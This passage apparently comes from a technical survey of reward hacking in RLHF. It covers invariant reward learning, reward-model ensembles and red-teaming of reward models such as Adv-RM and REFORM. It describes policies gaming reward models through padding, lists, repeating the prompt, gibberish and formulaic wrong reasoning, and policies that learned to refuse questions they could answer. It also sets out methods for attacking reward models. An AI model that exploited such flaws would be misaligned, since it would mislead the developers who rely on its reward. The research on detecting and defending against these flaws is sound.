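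The second theorem needs no stand-in, which makes it the relevant one for shortcuts that nobody has named. It uses several labellers and assumes that each one's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors, plus noise. If one labeller responds to factors 1 to 4 and another to factors 3 to 5, they share factors 3 and 4, and the theorem shows that a method can recover the shared ones. For those to be the quality factors, two more things must be true:

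- Every labeller responds to every quality factor.
- No shortcut influences all of the labellers.

Ng and colleagues point out that the guarantee fails if the labellers ignore a relevant factor or if a shortcut sways all of them. No method can recover the ignored factor or distinguish the shortcut from quality. For example, the guarantee would not hold if the labellers all preferred longer answers.

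These assumptions are easier to meet than IRM's in one respect, because labellers may care about accuracy to different degrees, as long as they all care about it. They are still demanding, because the labellers' weightings must vary enough to span the whole space of hidden factors, and the theorem requires each labeller's numerical rewards, whereas preference data usually record only choices.

The experiments test only the case with a known stand-in. The method trains a network to compress text into hidden factors and reconstruct the text from them, then fits a reward model to the factors that should be free of the shortcut. On simulated data, the recovered factors matched the true ones with an $R^2$ of 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

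For text, Ng and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." so that it usually appeared with correct answers in training, then varied how often it did so in the test data. In the worst case, their reward model picked the better response 63% of the time, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model, 54% for one with an invariance penalty, and 49% for random scores. In a second test, where a product review's topic predicted its sentiment, their model scored 60%, the ordinary one 31%, the one with the invariance penalty 34%, and random scores 49%. The method reduced reliance on the shortcut, but 60% is not far above guessing. They did not train a policy against any of these reward models.

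### Who decides what counts as quality

All of these methods need a judgement about which features matter, but it comes from a different source in each. In IRM it comes from whoever divides the data into settings, in CausalRM from the annotators' choices and the network's tendencies, and in Ng and colleagues' second theorem from whatever all the labellers respond to.

CROME relies on a language model to judge which features matter, and language models have blind spots, as the judges that accepted empty answers showed. If the model lists thoroughness as a quality and its improved answers are mostly longer, the generated pairs will teach the reward model to prefer longer answers. The irrelevant-question ties only partly protect against this, because a reward model could give every off-topic answer the same score and still prefer longer answers among those on topic.

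These methods can help against a shortcut that already appears in the data, even if nobody has named it, as with the reWordBench results and the photographs of smiling people. But settings, ties and labellers' choices all concern existing responses, so they do not constrain the score of a new kind of response that appears only under optimization. A reward model that relies on fewer irrelevant features may well handle these new responses better, but the theorems do not cover them.

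Testing this requires optimizing against the reward model, and CROME's tests did so only lightly. Srivastava and colleagues used best-of-n sampling, in which each reward model picked the best of up to 32 responses to each of 2,985 prompts, and GPT-4 compared their picks. With 4 responses per prompt, GPT-4 preferred CROME's pick 28% of the time and the ordinary reward model's 14% of the time. With 32 responses, those figures rose to 45% and 22%. The remaining comparisons were ties.

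Srivastava and colleagues take the steady advantage as a sign of robustness to rare shortcuts, which tend to show up when there are many draws. But the largest test involved about 95,500 responses in total, so a reply that the policy gives once in 100,000 draws would have affected about one comparison. The test also involved no training that could have made such a reply more common.

A tougher test of invariance itself comes from simulated robotics. In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) learned rewards from demonstrations of walking and running, treating each demonstrator as a setting and adding the IRM penalty. They then trained policies from scratch on the learned rewards for a million steps, in simulations with altered physical properties such as body mass and friction. With all three reward-learning algorithms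 they tried, the penalty led to policies that earned more true reward. The demonstrators were noisy copies of already trained policies, so they differed in simpler ways than human annotators do. Ovinnikov and colleagues also chose the penalty strength that performed best for each robot. They could do so because the simulator reports the true reward, which the developer of a language model does not have.

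## Scoring with several reward models at once

A reward model that has learned to ignore irrelevant features in its training data can still overrate a kind of response that first appears during optimization. An *ensemble*, a group of reward models that all score the same response, offers some protection. Models that started from different random values or were trained on different text may score such a response differently. If only one model overrates it, the others' lower scores can offset the error, even if nobody has identified the shortcut.

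Reward models with similar accuracy can still prefer different outputs. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models of 3 billion parameters to judge summaries. The models' accuracy on held-out comparisons averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked the same one 40% of the time.

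### Rules for combining the scores

With $k$ reward models, the simplest rule takes the mean of their scores. A more cautious rule takes the minimum, so a response does well only if every model scores it well. A third subtracts a multiple $c$ of the standard deviation $s$ of the scores, which penalizes responses the models disagree about:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}R_i,\qquad R_{\text{min}}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{pen}}=R_{\text{mean}}-c\,s.$$

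Suppose there are four models, an honest answer is worth 1, and an exploit is worth 0. The table shows what each rule does in four cases, with $c=1$.

| Response | True worth | The four scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit that one model overrates | 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.55 |
| Exploit that all four overrate | 0 | 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.03 | 1.8 | 1.88 |
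| Good answer that one model underrates | 1 | 1, 1, 1, −0.5 | 0.63 | −0.5 | −0.02 |

When one of the four reward models overrates the exploit by 3, every rule still ranks the exploit below the honest answer. A developer who trained only one reward model would have a one-in-four chance of getting the faulty one, and the policy would then learn the exploit.

When all four models overrate the exploit, every rule scores it above the honest answer. The standard deviation is only 0.15, too low to reveal the exploit. The penalty would reject this exploit only if $c$ were about 7, and at that setting it would also reject many good answers on which the models differ slightly.

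Each rule has its own cost. The mean fails if a single model is wrong by enough. In this example, the exploit wins once one model overrates it by more than 4, and a policy in training keeps looking for larger errors. The minimum stops that, but it follows whichever model is harshest, so the good answer in the last row loses to a worthless reply that all four models correctly score at 0. The penalty narrowly makes the same mistake, and somebody has to choose $c$. (Other pessimistic objectives come with proofs, which these simple rules lack.)

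The minimum and the penalty also need scores with a common zero point. Since the Bradley–Terry loss uses only score gaps, a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing its loss. If one of four models scores every response to a prompt ten points below the others, the minimum is always that model's score, and the other three have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores toward zero.

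### Varying only the fine-tuning seed

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these rules with the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels, and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. The five members of each ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. For the third rule, they subtracted the variance instead of the standard deviation. Variance is in squared units, so its coefficient needs retuning if the scale of the scores changes.

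With best-of-n sampling up to $n = 12{,}500$, ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the members' scores still led to overoptimization, but taking the minimum or penalizing variance did not. Ensembles of four and five members performed about the same.

Ensembles reduced overoptimization less under reinforcement learning. With PPO, taking the minimum score or penalizing variance eliminated overoptimization only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model required a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

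With noisy labels, the variance among the members' scores grew about 2.5 times during training when the policy trained on their mean, but by only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had therefore moved toward responses that only some members overrated. Different seeds had produced different errors, and the penalty kept the policy away from them, which helps explain the gains.

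These experiments could reveal only errors that the gold model did not share, because an exploit that also raised the gold model's score would have counted as an improvement.

### Varying the pretraining as well

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks and looked at what the policies wrote. They pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times. They compared five-member *fine-tune ensembles*, whose members all come from the same pretrained model, with five-member *pretrain ensembles*, whose members each come from a different one.

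The table shows how well reward models with 3 billion parameters chose the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post. Each figure is the share of prompts on which a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the policy before optimization. A single reward model scored 85.3%.

| Combination rule | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
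| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% |

Varying the pretraining across reward models more than doubled the gain from ensembling, while the rule for combining their scores mattered less. The cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models, where Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that random variation between models is a bigger problem.

In reinforcement learning, pretrain ensembles again did best, but they did not prevent reward hacking. With the smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the policy's score from the larger reward model, even though a weaker penalty should have let the policy improve further. The score fell from −0.34 to −0.82 with a pretrain ensemble and from −0.46 to −1.78 with a single model.

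The policies' outputs showed which shortcuts had survived the ensemble. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. On the third task, training for factual consistency made summaries shorter and removed numbers from them. Policies trained on individual members changed in the same ways as policies trained on the ensemble. Lists were a partial exception, since policies trained on only three of the five members produced them at the same rate as those trained on the ensemble.

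Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble's uncertainty estimates are good near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but too low far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. A shortcut that appears only under optimization is likely to be far from the training data, so an ensemble may be least reliable at detecting it.

### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

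Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can find an error that all the ensemble's members share. Each member's score for response $y$ is $R_j(y)=q(y)+e_j(y)$, where $q$ is true quality and $e_j$ is that member's error. Adding any function $h(y)$ to the quality and subtracting it from every error leaves the scores unchanged, and so also the disagreement between them. In the worked example, four scores near 2 could come from an exploit worth 0 or an excellent answer worth 2, and only evidence from outside the ensemble can distinguish the two.

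A standard formula shows how much averaging helps when errors are partly shared. If each of $J$ members has error variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between two members' errors is $\rho$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right),\qquad J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

The second quantity, the effective number of members, is how many independent models would reduce the variance by the same amount. With $\rho=0.4$, four members have an effective number of 1.8, and adding more cannot raise it above 2.5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging more reward models brings the result closer to the true reward, but its theorem assumes independent draws. An average of independent draws approaches the training process's average output, which equals the true reward only if the process has no consistent bias.

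In practice, judges' errors are highly correlated, even between models from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people per question. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

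Better ways of weighting the votes hardly helped. The established methods Kohli tried, some of which had access to the correct answers, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. In an audit by Afrin and Shihab, five judges picked the best of 32 solutions to school maths problems, and no other combination rule tested did measurably better than the plain mean. But the policy solved only 3% of the problems, so the audit could have missed modest differences.

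### When a policy trains against several judges

These measurements come from fixed questions or from choosing among samples. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using four evaluators built on different model families. The evaluators were not shown the correct answers. The reward was the average log probability they gave to "Yes" when asked whether the policy's answer was correct.

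Averaging the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities penalizes a single low score more than averaging the probabilities themselves. If three evaluators give 0.99 and the fourth gives 0.01, the ordinary mean is about 0.75, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of 0.31. Even with this average, accuracy improved at first but collapsed late in training, while the reward kept rising, though more smoothly than with a single evaluator. The policy had settled on formulaic reasoning that most evaluators scored highly even though the solutions were wrong. One of the four evaluators was the policy itself, which may have made the ensemble easier to exploit, but the other three did not change during training.

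Shared errors can also make a policy stop doing something it does well. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained policies to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 otherwise, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. The judges had to be strict, or the policies would never have learned to abstain. Judges from four developers doubted correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. When one of these judges rejected a correct answer, two or more of the others made the same mistake 76–88% of the time.

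Letting five judges vote did not solve this. The majority rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers about such capitals, and the two policies trained on these verdicts then refused questions on 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. Taking the minimum score would not have helped either, since it gives even more weight to a single judge's low score.

### Variety at lower cost

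A full ensemble takes a lot of compute to run because every member must score every response. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, found that an ensemble of four took 4.04 times as long as a single model to score responses. Researchers have tried to get similar benefits from a single network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three scoring layers on one shared model and reached about the same gold reward as three separate reward models.

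Fu and Xue train several *experts* and then merge them into one ordinary reward model. They make eight experts by copying parts of a language model's layers. One expert processes every input, and the other seven specialize during training because the network sends them different inputs. After training, Fu and Xue average the experts' parameters, using weights fitted to preference data. The merged model scores responses as fast as a single reward model but takes about twice as long to train.

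The results are mixed. Policies trained on the merged model usually earned more gold reward than policies trained on four-member ensembles, but it still fell after peaking. In comparisons judged by GPT-4.1 nano, the best version won 22.0% of the time against the mean ensemble, lost 17.6%, and tied the rest. A version that used fewer experts at a time lost more often than it won. In one setting, gold reward declined after its peak with the merged model but generally kept rising with the unmerged one, so merging may remove some useful variety. All the experts also start as identical copies and train on the same data, so there is no reason to expect them to share fewer errors than the members of a fine-tune ensemble. Because the merged model gives only one score, there is also no disagreement to penalize.

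Another approach varies the scoring criteria instead of the models. Some developers give a judge a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each prompt, and reward the weighted share that a response meets. A policy can learn a cheap way to meet a criterion that appears in every rubric, for example by opening each answer with a tidy summary to look well organized. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step:

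$$\tilde R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_i m_i w_i v_i(x,y)}{\sum_i m_i w_i}.$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets criterion $i$ and 0 if not, $w_i$ is the criterion's weight, and $m_i$ is 1 for the criteria kept at that step and 0 for the rest. Within a step, the same criteria apply to all responses to a prompt, so their scores are comparable. The judge assesses the full list anyway, so the method adds no judge calls.

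Yang, Guo and colleagues trained policies against a weaker judge and tested them on other prompts with a stronger one. For a policy with 8 billion parameters, leaving out half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. Scores still declined during training, but more slowly. On the science questions, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when all the criteria were used. Leaving out 30–50% of the criteria worked best, and leaving out 60% made the medical result worse than using them all. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the responses was also worse than leaving the criteria unchanged.

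Their analysis suggests why the effect is limited. Randomly omitting criteria does not change which responses get more reward on average, apart from a change of scale that the training algorithm removes. It adds noise, especially when a response's advantage depends on a single criterion. This noise slows the learning of a shortcut that satisfies one criterion, but the shortcut still gets more reward on average.

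Rubrics can also repeat the same criterion in different words. If a requirement appears three times and each copy is independently dropped with 50% probability, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises that to 50%, and this improved results at every model size. But the same judge still assesses every criterion, so dropout offers little protection against an exploit that makes the judge more lenient on all of them.

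### Choosing members and measuring what they share

A weak member can make an ensemble worse, so each member should be hard to exploit on its own. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on maths problems against individual judges and measured how much more often each judge accepted wrong answers as training went on. On a scale where 0 means no more often than at the start and 1 means always, three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different families reached 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were generally harder to exploit, as was the larger judge within a family. But two judges with nearly equal accuracy on the same policy's answers ended at 0.80 and 0.98, so a short training run against each candidate is more informative than its accuracy alone.

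The reward models in an ensemble should differ as much as possible, including in their pretraining and preference data, and above all in the information they use. Using evaluators from four model families did not keep Rentschler and Roberts's policy from failing, but in a long training run with a single evaluator, accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator was shown the correct answer on 10% of prompts. With answers shown on 1% of prompts, accuracy declined only slightly.

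To measure shared errors, developers need a sample of responses with trusted labels. Kohli's procedure records a 1 for each item a judge gets wrong and a 0 for each it gets right, computes the correlation between every pair of judges, and puts the average into the formula for $J_{\text{eff}}$. Counting the items that every judge gets wrong also helps, because an average correlation can hide them. Yue and Vance also recommend that, before training, developers take the answers the untrained policy gives consistently and count how many the judge rejects for each kind of question.

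Using one stronger judge to supply the trusted labels can be misleading because, as Afrin and Shihab show, the judge's random errors look exactly like errors shared by all the reward models. They suggest checking against two sources that work differently, such as an exact test and a separate judge. When they compared two judges from different model families, the correlation between the judges' scores was 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so human labels are hard to replace for open-ended tasks.

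These checks all use ordinary responses. Letting one member pick the best of many samples and having the others score its picks takes little compute and gets closer to the responses that optimization will produce. In Eisenstein and colleagues' summarization test, the choosing member's average score rose from 0.67 for a random summary to 2.88 for the best of 64. Members with the same pretraining gave those picks 2.63, and members with different pretraining gave them 2.35. The gap shows that some of the apparent gain came from errors the other members did not share. The rest could be real improvement or shared error, and only an outside check can separate them, so comparing members' scores is more useful for finding attacks than for proving that none exist.

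An ensemble that beats its best member would be better evidence of real diversity, since an ensemble can beat its average member just by diluting the weak ones. Its members should also all fail together about as rarely as they would if their errors were independent. Kohli's panel failed both tests. The most direct evidence would come from training one policy against the ensemble and one against each member alone, then having people compare the outputs. If the members' errors differ, the exploits that appear in the single-member runs should be absent from the ensemble run. Eisenstein and colleagues made this comparison with automatic measures and found that the lists, padding and copying remained in the ensemble run.

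## Attacking the reward model before training begins

An ensemble can limit the damage when a policy exploits a reward model's flaw during training. Developers can also search for flaws before training the policy by *red-teaming* the reward model, a security term for attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. They look for bad responses that the reward model scores highly, then add them to its training data as examples to reject.

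Searching for responses that the reward model scores highly can turn up kinds of response that appear nowhere in the preference data. It is hard to tell which of these high-scoring responses are bad. The true reward would identify them, but developers who could query it easily would train the policy on it directly.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagined the reward function as an agent of its own, which would look for situations that the trained system rates highly and a person rates poorly. By 2018, researchers had proposed training agents to find weaknesses in a learned reward model, then having people review the failures and add them to the preference data. They warned that this might take more data than developers could afford.

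### Training a policy to attack

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, replace the human reviewer with a second reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a separate policy, the attacker, to write responses that the target reward model scores well and the second one scores badly. The attacker's reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x),\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

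$R_1$ is the target's score and $R_2$ is the second model's, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. The constant $C$ ensures that a response below the threshold always receives a lower reward than one above it.

Bukharin and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 8 and 12, so the attacker gains most by lowering the second model's score while keeping the target's score above average. With $\lambda=10$ and a threshold of 0, the attacker's reward is 30.5 for gibberish that scores 0.5 on the target and −3 on the second model, compared with −9 for a good answer that scores 1 on both.

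One round of Adv-RM has four steps:

1. Train the attacker, starting from an ordinary instruction-following model, and collect the responses it writes along the way.
2. Keep the responses that score above the threshold and on which the two models disagree unusually strongly, at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average disagreement on the reference policy's responses.
3. Pair each one with a reference-policy response that the target scores above average. Label the ordinary response as preferred and the attack as rejected, without asking a person.
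4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.

The next round attacks the new reward model. Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds, when their attacks no longer succeeded.

They first tested the attack using the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. The two reward models in the attack had 8 billion parameters each and differed only in the order of their training data. Under the stricter of two tests, an attack succeeded if the target model scored the response above average and the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 test prompts. Replacing words with synonyms and rewriting the text in another style never succeeded, although both methods had many more attempts per prompt.

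Training a policy against the target reward model for three times the best number of steps succeeded on only 1.3% of prompts. The over-optimized policy often still wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Ordinary training is therefore an inefficient way to find a reward model's worst flaws, though those flaws could matter later.

The full attack succeeded 92.9% of the time on the training prompts. The success rate fell to 73.3% without the filter, to 16.4% when both models' scores had equal weight, and to zero without the threshold.

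Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading public reward models. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the adversarial response above an ordinary one but human annotators judged it worse. The annotators compared about 50 pairs of responses per method.

| Target reward model | Synonym replacement | Ordinary over-optimization | Adv-RM | A flaw that Adv-RM found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
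| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 19.6% | 20.0% | 100% | High scores for repeating the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13.2% | 23.6% | 83.0% | High scores for long text with gibberish in the middle |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 17.9% | 17.7% | 78.9% | High scores for text without punctuation |

When the language model Llama 405B replaced the annotators as judge, the attacks' success rate against the 70-billion-parameter target dropped from 83% to 24%. Llama's verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the two responses were swapped, which may explain part of the drop. Bukharin and colleagues also suspect that the attacks fooled the language-model judges.

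Each reward model had its own flaws, and attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other. This failure to transfer is weaker evidence of diversity than it seems, because the attack on the 340-billion-parameter model used the 70-billion-parameter model as its second scorer. The attacker therefore received a higher reward for responses that the smaller model scored badly.

### When disagreement indicates a bad response

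In the gold-model experiment, Bukharin and colleagues also measured how well disagreement between the two reward models predicted quality. On ordinary responses from the reference policy, disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold reward (−0.05). On the attacker's responses, where disagreement was much higher, the correlation was −0.70.

They conclude that disagreement is useful for finding attacks but that penalizing it throughout policy training would mostly add noise. This fits the mixed results of disagreement penalties described earlier. A penalty helps little while the policy writes ordinary answers, but it could help once the policy drifts toward responses that only some models overrate, as it did in Coste and colleagues' runs with noisy labels.

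### What training on the attacks changed

With real preference data, policies could train against the repaired reward models for about three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared, although the figure was closer to two in some comparisons. Two language-model judges and a separate reward model were used to measure this on 128 prompts. In the gold-model setting, the highest gold reward improved only slightly, and the main benefit was that gold reward declined less afterwards.

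This is stronger evidence than a failed attack alone, because the policy that optimized against the repaired model had played no part in the attack. But it shows only that hacking came later. The improvement would hardly have shown up on an ordinary accuracy test, since the RewardBench score rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%.

Adding many more attack pairs made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfits to the attacks because they resemble one another. A third round brought little benefit. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary reward-model and policy training.

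### Attacks that don't need a second reward model

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, judge a response by the policy that wrote it. To find bad responses with high scores, their method, REFORM, starts with a policy trained on reversed preferences, which tends to write what people would reject. At each step it takes that policy's five most likely next tokens and picks the one that maximizes

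$$r(x,y_{\le i})+\alpha\log\pi^-(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}).$$

The first term is the reward model's score for the text so far, and the second, weighted by $\alpha$, favours tokens to which the reversed policy $\pi^-$ assigns high probability, which keeps the text readable. The score is only a rough guide because the reward model was trained on complete responses. REFORM also steers a well-behaved policy toward low scores to find good responses that the reward model underrates.

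Both searches found responses with strange scores. Misspelled instructions for stealing personal data scored 6.0, higher than the dataset's preferred response, which scored 3.4. A refusal with random capitals and typos scored −1.2, while a harmful answer scored 2.1.

To repair the reward model, Pathmanathan and Huang apply the search to the 5% of training pairs that the model ranks most confidently. They add the variants that reverse the ranking to the dataset and retrain from scratch. In tests with padding, repetition, misspelling and capitalization, the repaired models usually lost less accuracy than ordinary ones, though capitalization was a partial exception. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell by 0.6 points on one dataset and 1.7 on the other. Fine-tuning the existing reward model on only the new examples takes less compute, but on the second dataset it cut accuracy from 68.8% to 51.5%,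 barely above chance.

REFORM found more underrated good responses than random edits or prompting a language model did, but had no clear advantage in finding overrated bad ones, which matter more for reward hacking. When it considered ten or more tokens at each step, it found more overrated responses, but the text became less readable. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim that their repaired models are universally robust.

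In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) search for requests that expose a reward model's mistakes about safety. A language model combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a harmful request that looks legitimate, such as a forensics expert asking how to fake a video for a courtroom demonstration. It also writes a harmful answer and a safe one. If the reward model scores the harmful answer highly, the example goes into a repair set. This set also includes harmful answers that the policy wrote and the reward model overrated, general preference data, and examples that discourage needless refusals.

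Fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter reward model on this mixture raised its RewardBench safety score from 93.2% to 97.6%, and its score on the hardest safety subset from 78.7% to 94.8%. Scores for chat and reasoning fell by 0.4 points or less, but accuracy on harmless requests that deserve an answer fell from 95.2% to 93.4%. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the list of topics and tactics limits what the search can find. The search would miss a flaw unrelated to harmful requests, such as a high score for missing punctuation.

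### Putting the weakness into words

These attacks produce examples, and someone still has to work out what the examples have in common. If developers can describe the weakness, it becomes a known shortcut that they can look for in other reward models.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose these descriptions. The explainer receives a prompt and two responses and suggests why the reward model scored one higher, for example because it restates the user's situation. To test the suggestion, another language model adds the feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score. This second model is told to change nothing else. He, Wu and colleagues then train the explainer to favour descriptions that pass both tests.

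For three target reward models, 38–48% of the trained explainers' descriptions passed both tests, compared with 35–38% of GPT-4o's. Even with a trained explainer, more than half of the descriptions failed at least one test, so the edits are still necessary. A description can also pass both tests for the wrong reason if the editor changes something else along with the feature.

From 50 response pairs scored by one reward model, He and colleagues identified six suspicious preferences:

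- padding that repeats the same content
- polished, prestigious wording
- repeating the user's context
- adding related topics that nobody asked about
- more assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

Language models helped decide which preferences were unrelated to quality. That decision is difficult for the last item, stated confidence levels, because an invented level makes an answer worse but an accurate one makes it more useful. A repair that trains a reward model to penalize every stated confidence level could lower the scores of honest answers.

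To repair the reward models, they rewrote rejected responses to include one of the suspicious features, left the preferred responses unchanged, and fine-tuned the models on this targeted data. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the models on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. On RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to known kinds of hacking, targeted data raised one model's score by 7.6 points and another's by 8.5, while ordinary data raised them by 4.6 and 6.0. Much of the improvement on that benchmark came from extra training of any kind. Targeted data mattered more on JudgeBiasBench, which tests for biases in judging. It raised the two models' scores by 7.8 and 5.5 points, compared with 2.5 and 1.1 for ordinary data. The third model, which started with the highest scores, gained about a point on each benchmark.

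Another way to state a weakness precisely is to write it as code. In Ravuru and Srivastava's *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns as short programs that return true or false. The method runs each program on the whole dataset, keeps the patterns that predict a label, and checks them again on held-out data. It then edits a pattern out of the text to see whether a trained model's prediction changes.

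The editing step matters because a model may ignore a pattern that is common in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava found ten predictive patterns in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. One language model relied on nine of them and another on six. Neither relied on a pattern that made one label's odds ten times higher.

On preference data, they only searched for patterns in RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models, and did not test whether any reward model relied on these patterns. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals predicted the label almost perfectly, and in the factual questions, headings were predictive. A reward model could therefore do well on parts of the benchmark by recognizing surface features, although a refusal is sometimes the right answer. In the questions about following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns survived.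 Either those questions have no surface shortcuts, or they have shortcuts that short programs cannot express.

Code can easily detect missing punctuation or a repeated prompt, the flaws that Adv-RM found in two of its targets. But UNMASK could detect them only if the data already contained enough such responses, and it cannot detect a shortcut that depends on meaning, such as flattery in new wording.

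### Removing a weakness that already has a name

Once developers have named a weakness, they may be able to reduce it without retraining. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit only the last step of the reward model, which turns its internal summary $h$ of a response into a score $w\cdot h+b$. They start with a list of attributes, including length, formatting, confidence, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and emoji. For each attribute $a$, they train a detector $z_a$ and compute the direction $C_a=\mathrm{Cov}(h,z_a)$ in which the summary changes along with it. The edit is

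$$w'=w-\lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C_a}{C_a\cdot C_a}\,C_a.$$

The covariance between the score and the detected attribute is $w\cdot C_a$, and the edit multiplies it by $1-\lambda$. With $\lambda=1$, the score no longer rises or falls on average with the attribute. The method chooses the $\lambda$ that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference data by more than a set amount. For each new dataset, it also selects the attributes that most affect the scores, without needing to know which responses people preferred.

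Across five reward models, combining several edits raised average accuracy by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three benchmarks designed to expose such biases. The 18.0-point gain was on a set of human choices that conflict with style, where accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. That is about the same as guessing, so removing the misleading preference did not give the reward models a reliable way to recognize the better answer.

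The edits helped when policies trained against the reward model. A 4-billion-parameter policy's average answer grew from 274 words to 331 with the original reward model, but only to 285 with the edited one. An independent language-model judge also rated the answers slightly higher with the edited version, at 4.53 out of 10 instead of 4.29. For a second policy, quality was practically the same with either version, but the edits reduced padding and sycophancy.

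A single direction cannot capture every flaw. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) distinguish biases that such edits can reduce from those they cannot. They found that five high-quality reward models still had preferences for length, sycophancy and overconfidence, despite earlier work on all three. They also found new preferences for the styles of particular models and for the order of answers. BIASREDUCER could not have corrected either preference until somebody added it to the list.

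### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack proves that the reward model has a flaw, provided that somebody confirms the response is bad. Failed attacks are weaker evidence, because they rule out only the flaws that the attacker was able to find. After two rounds of Adv-RM, the attacker could no longer find responses that the target model scored well and the second model scored badly, but the target could still have other flaws.

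Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a response that every reward model overrates. The attacker's reward implies a stronger limitation, which they do not state: training would push the attacker away from such a response even if it found one. With $\lambda=10$, an exploit that scores 3 on both models gets the attacker a reward of −27, compared with −9 for an ordinary good answer.

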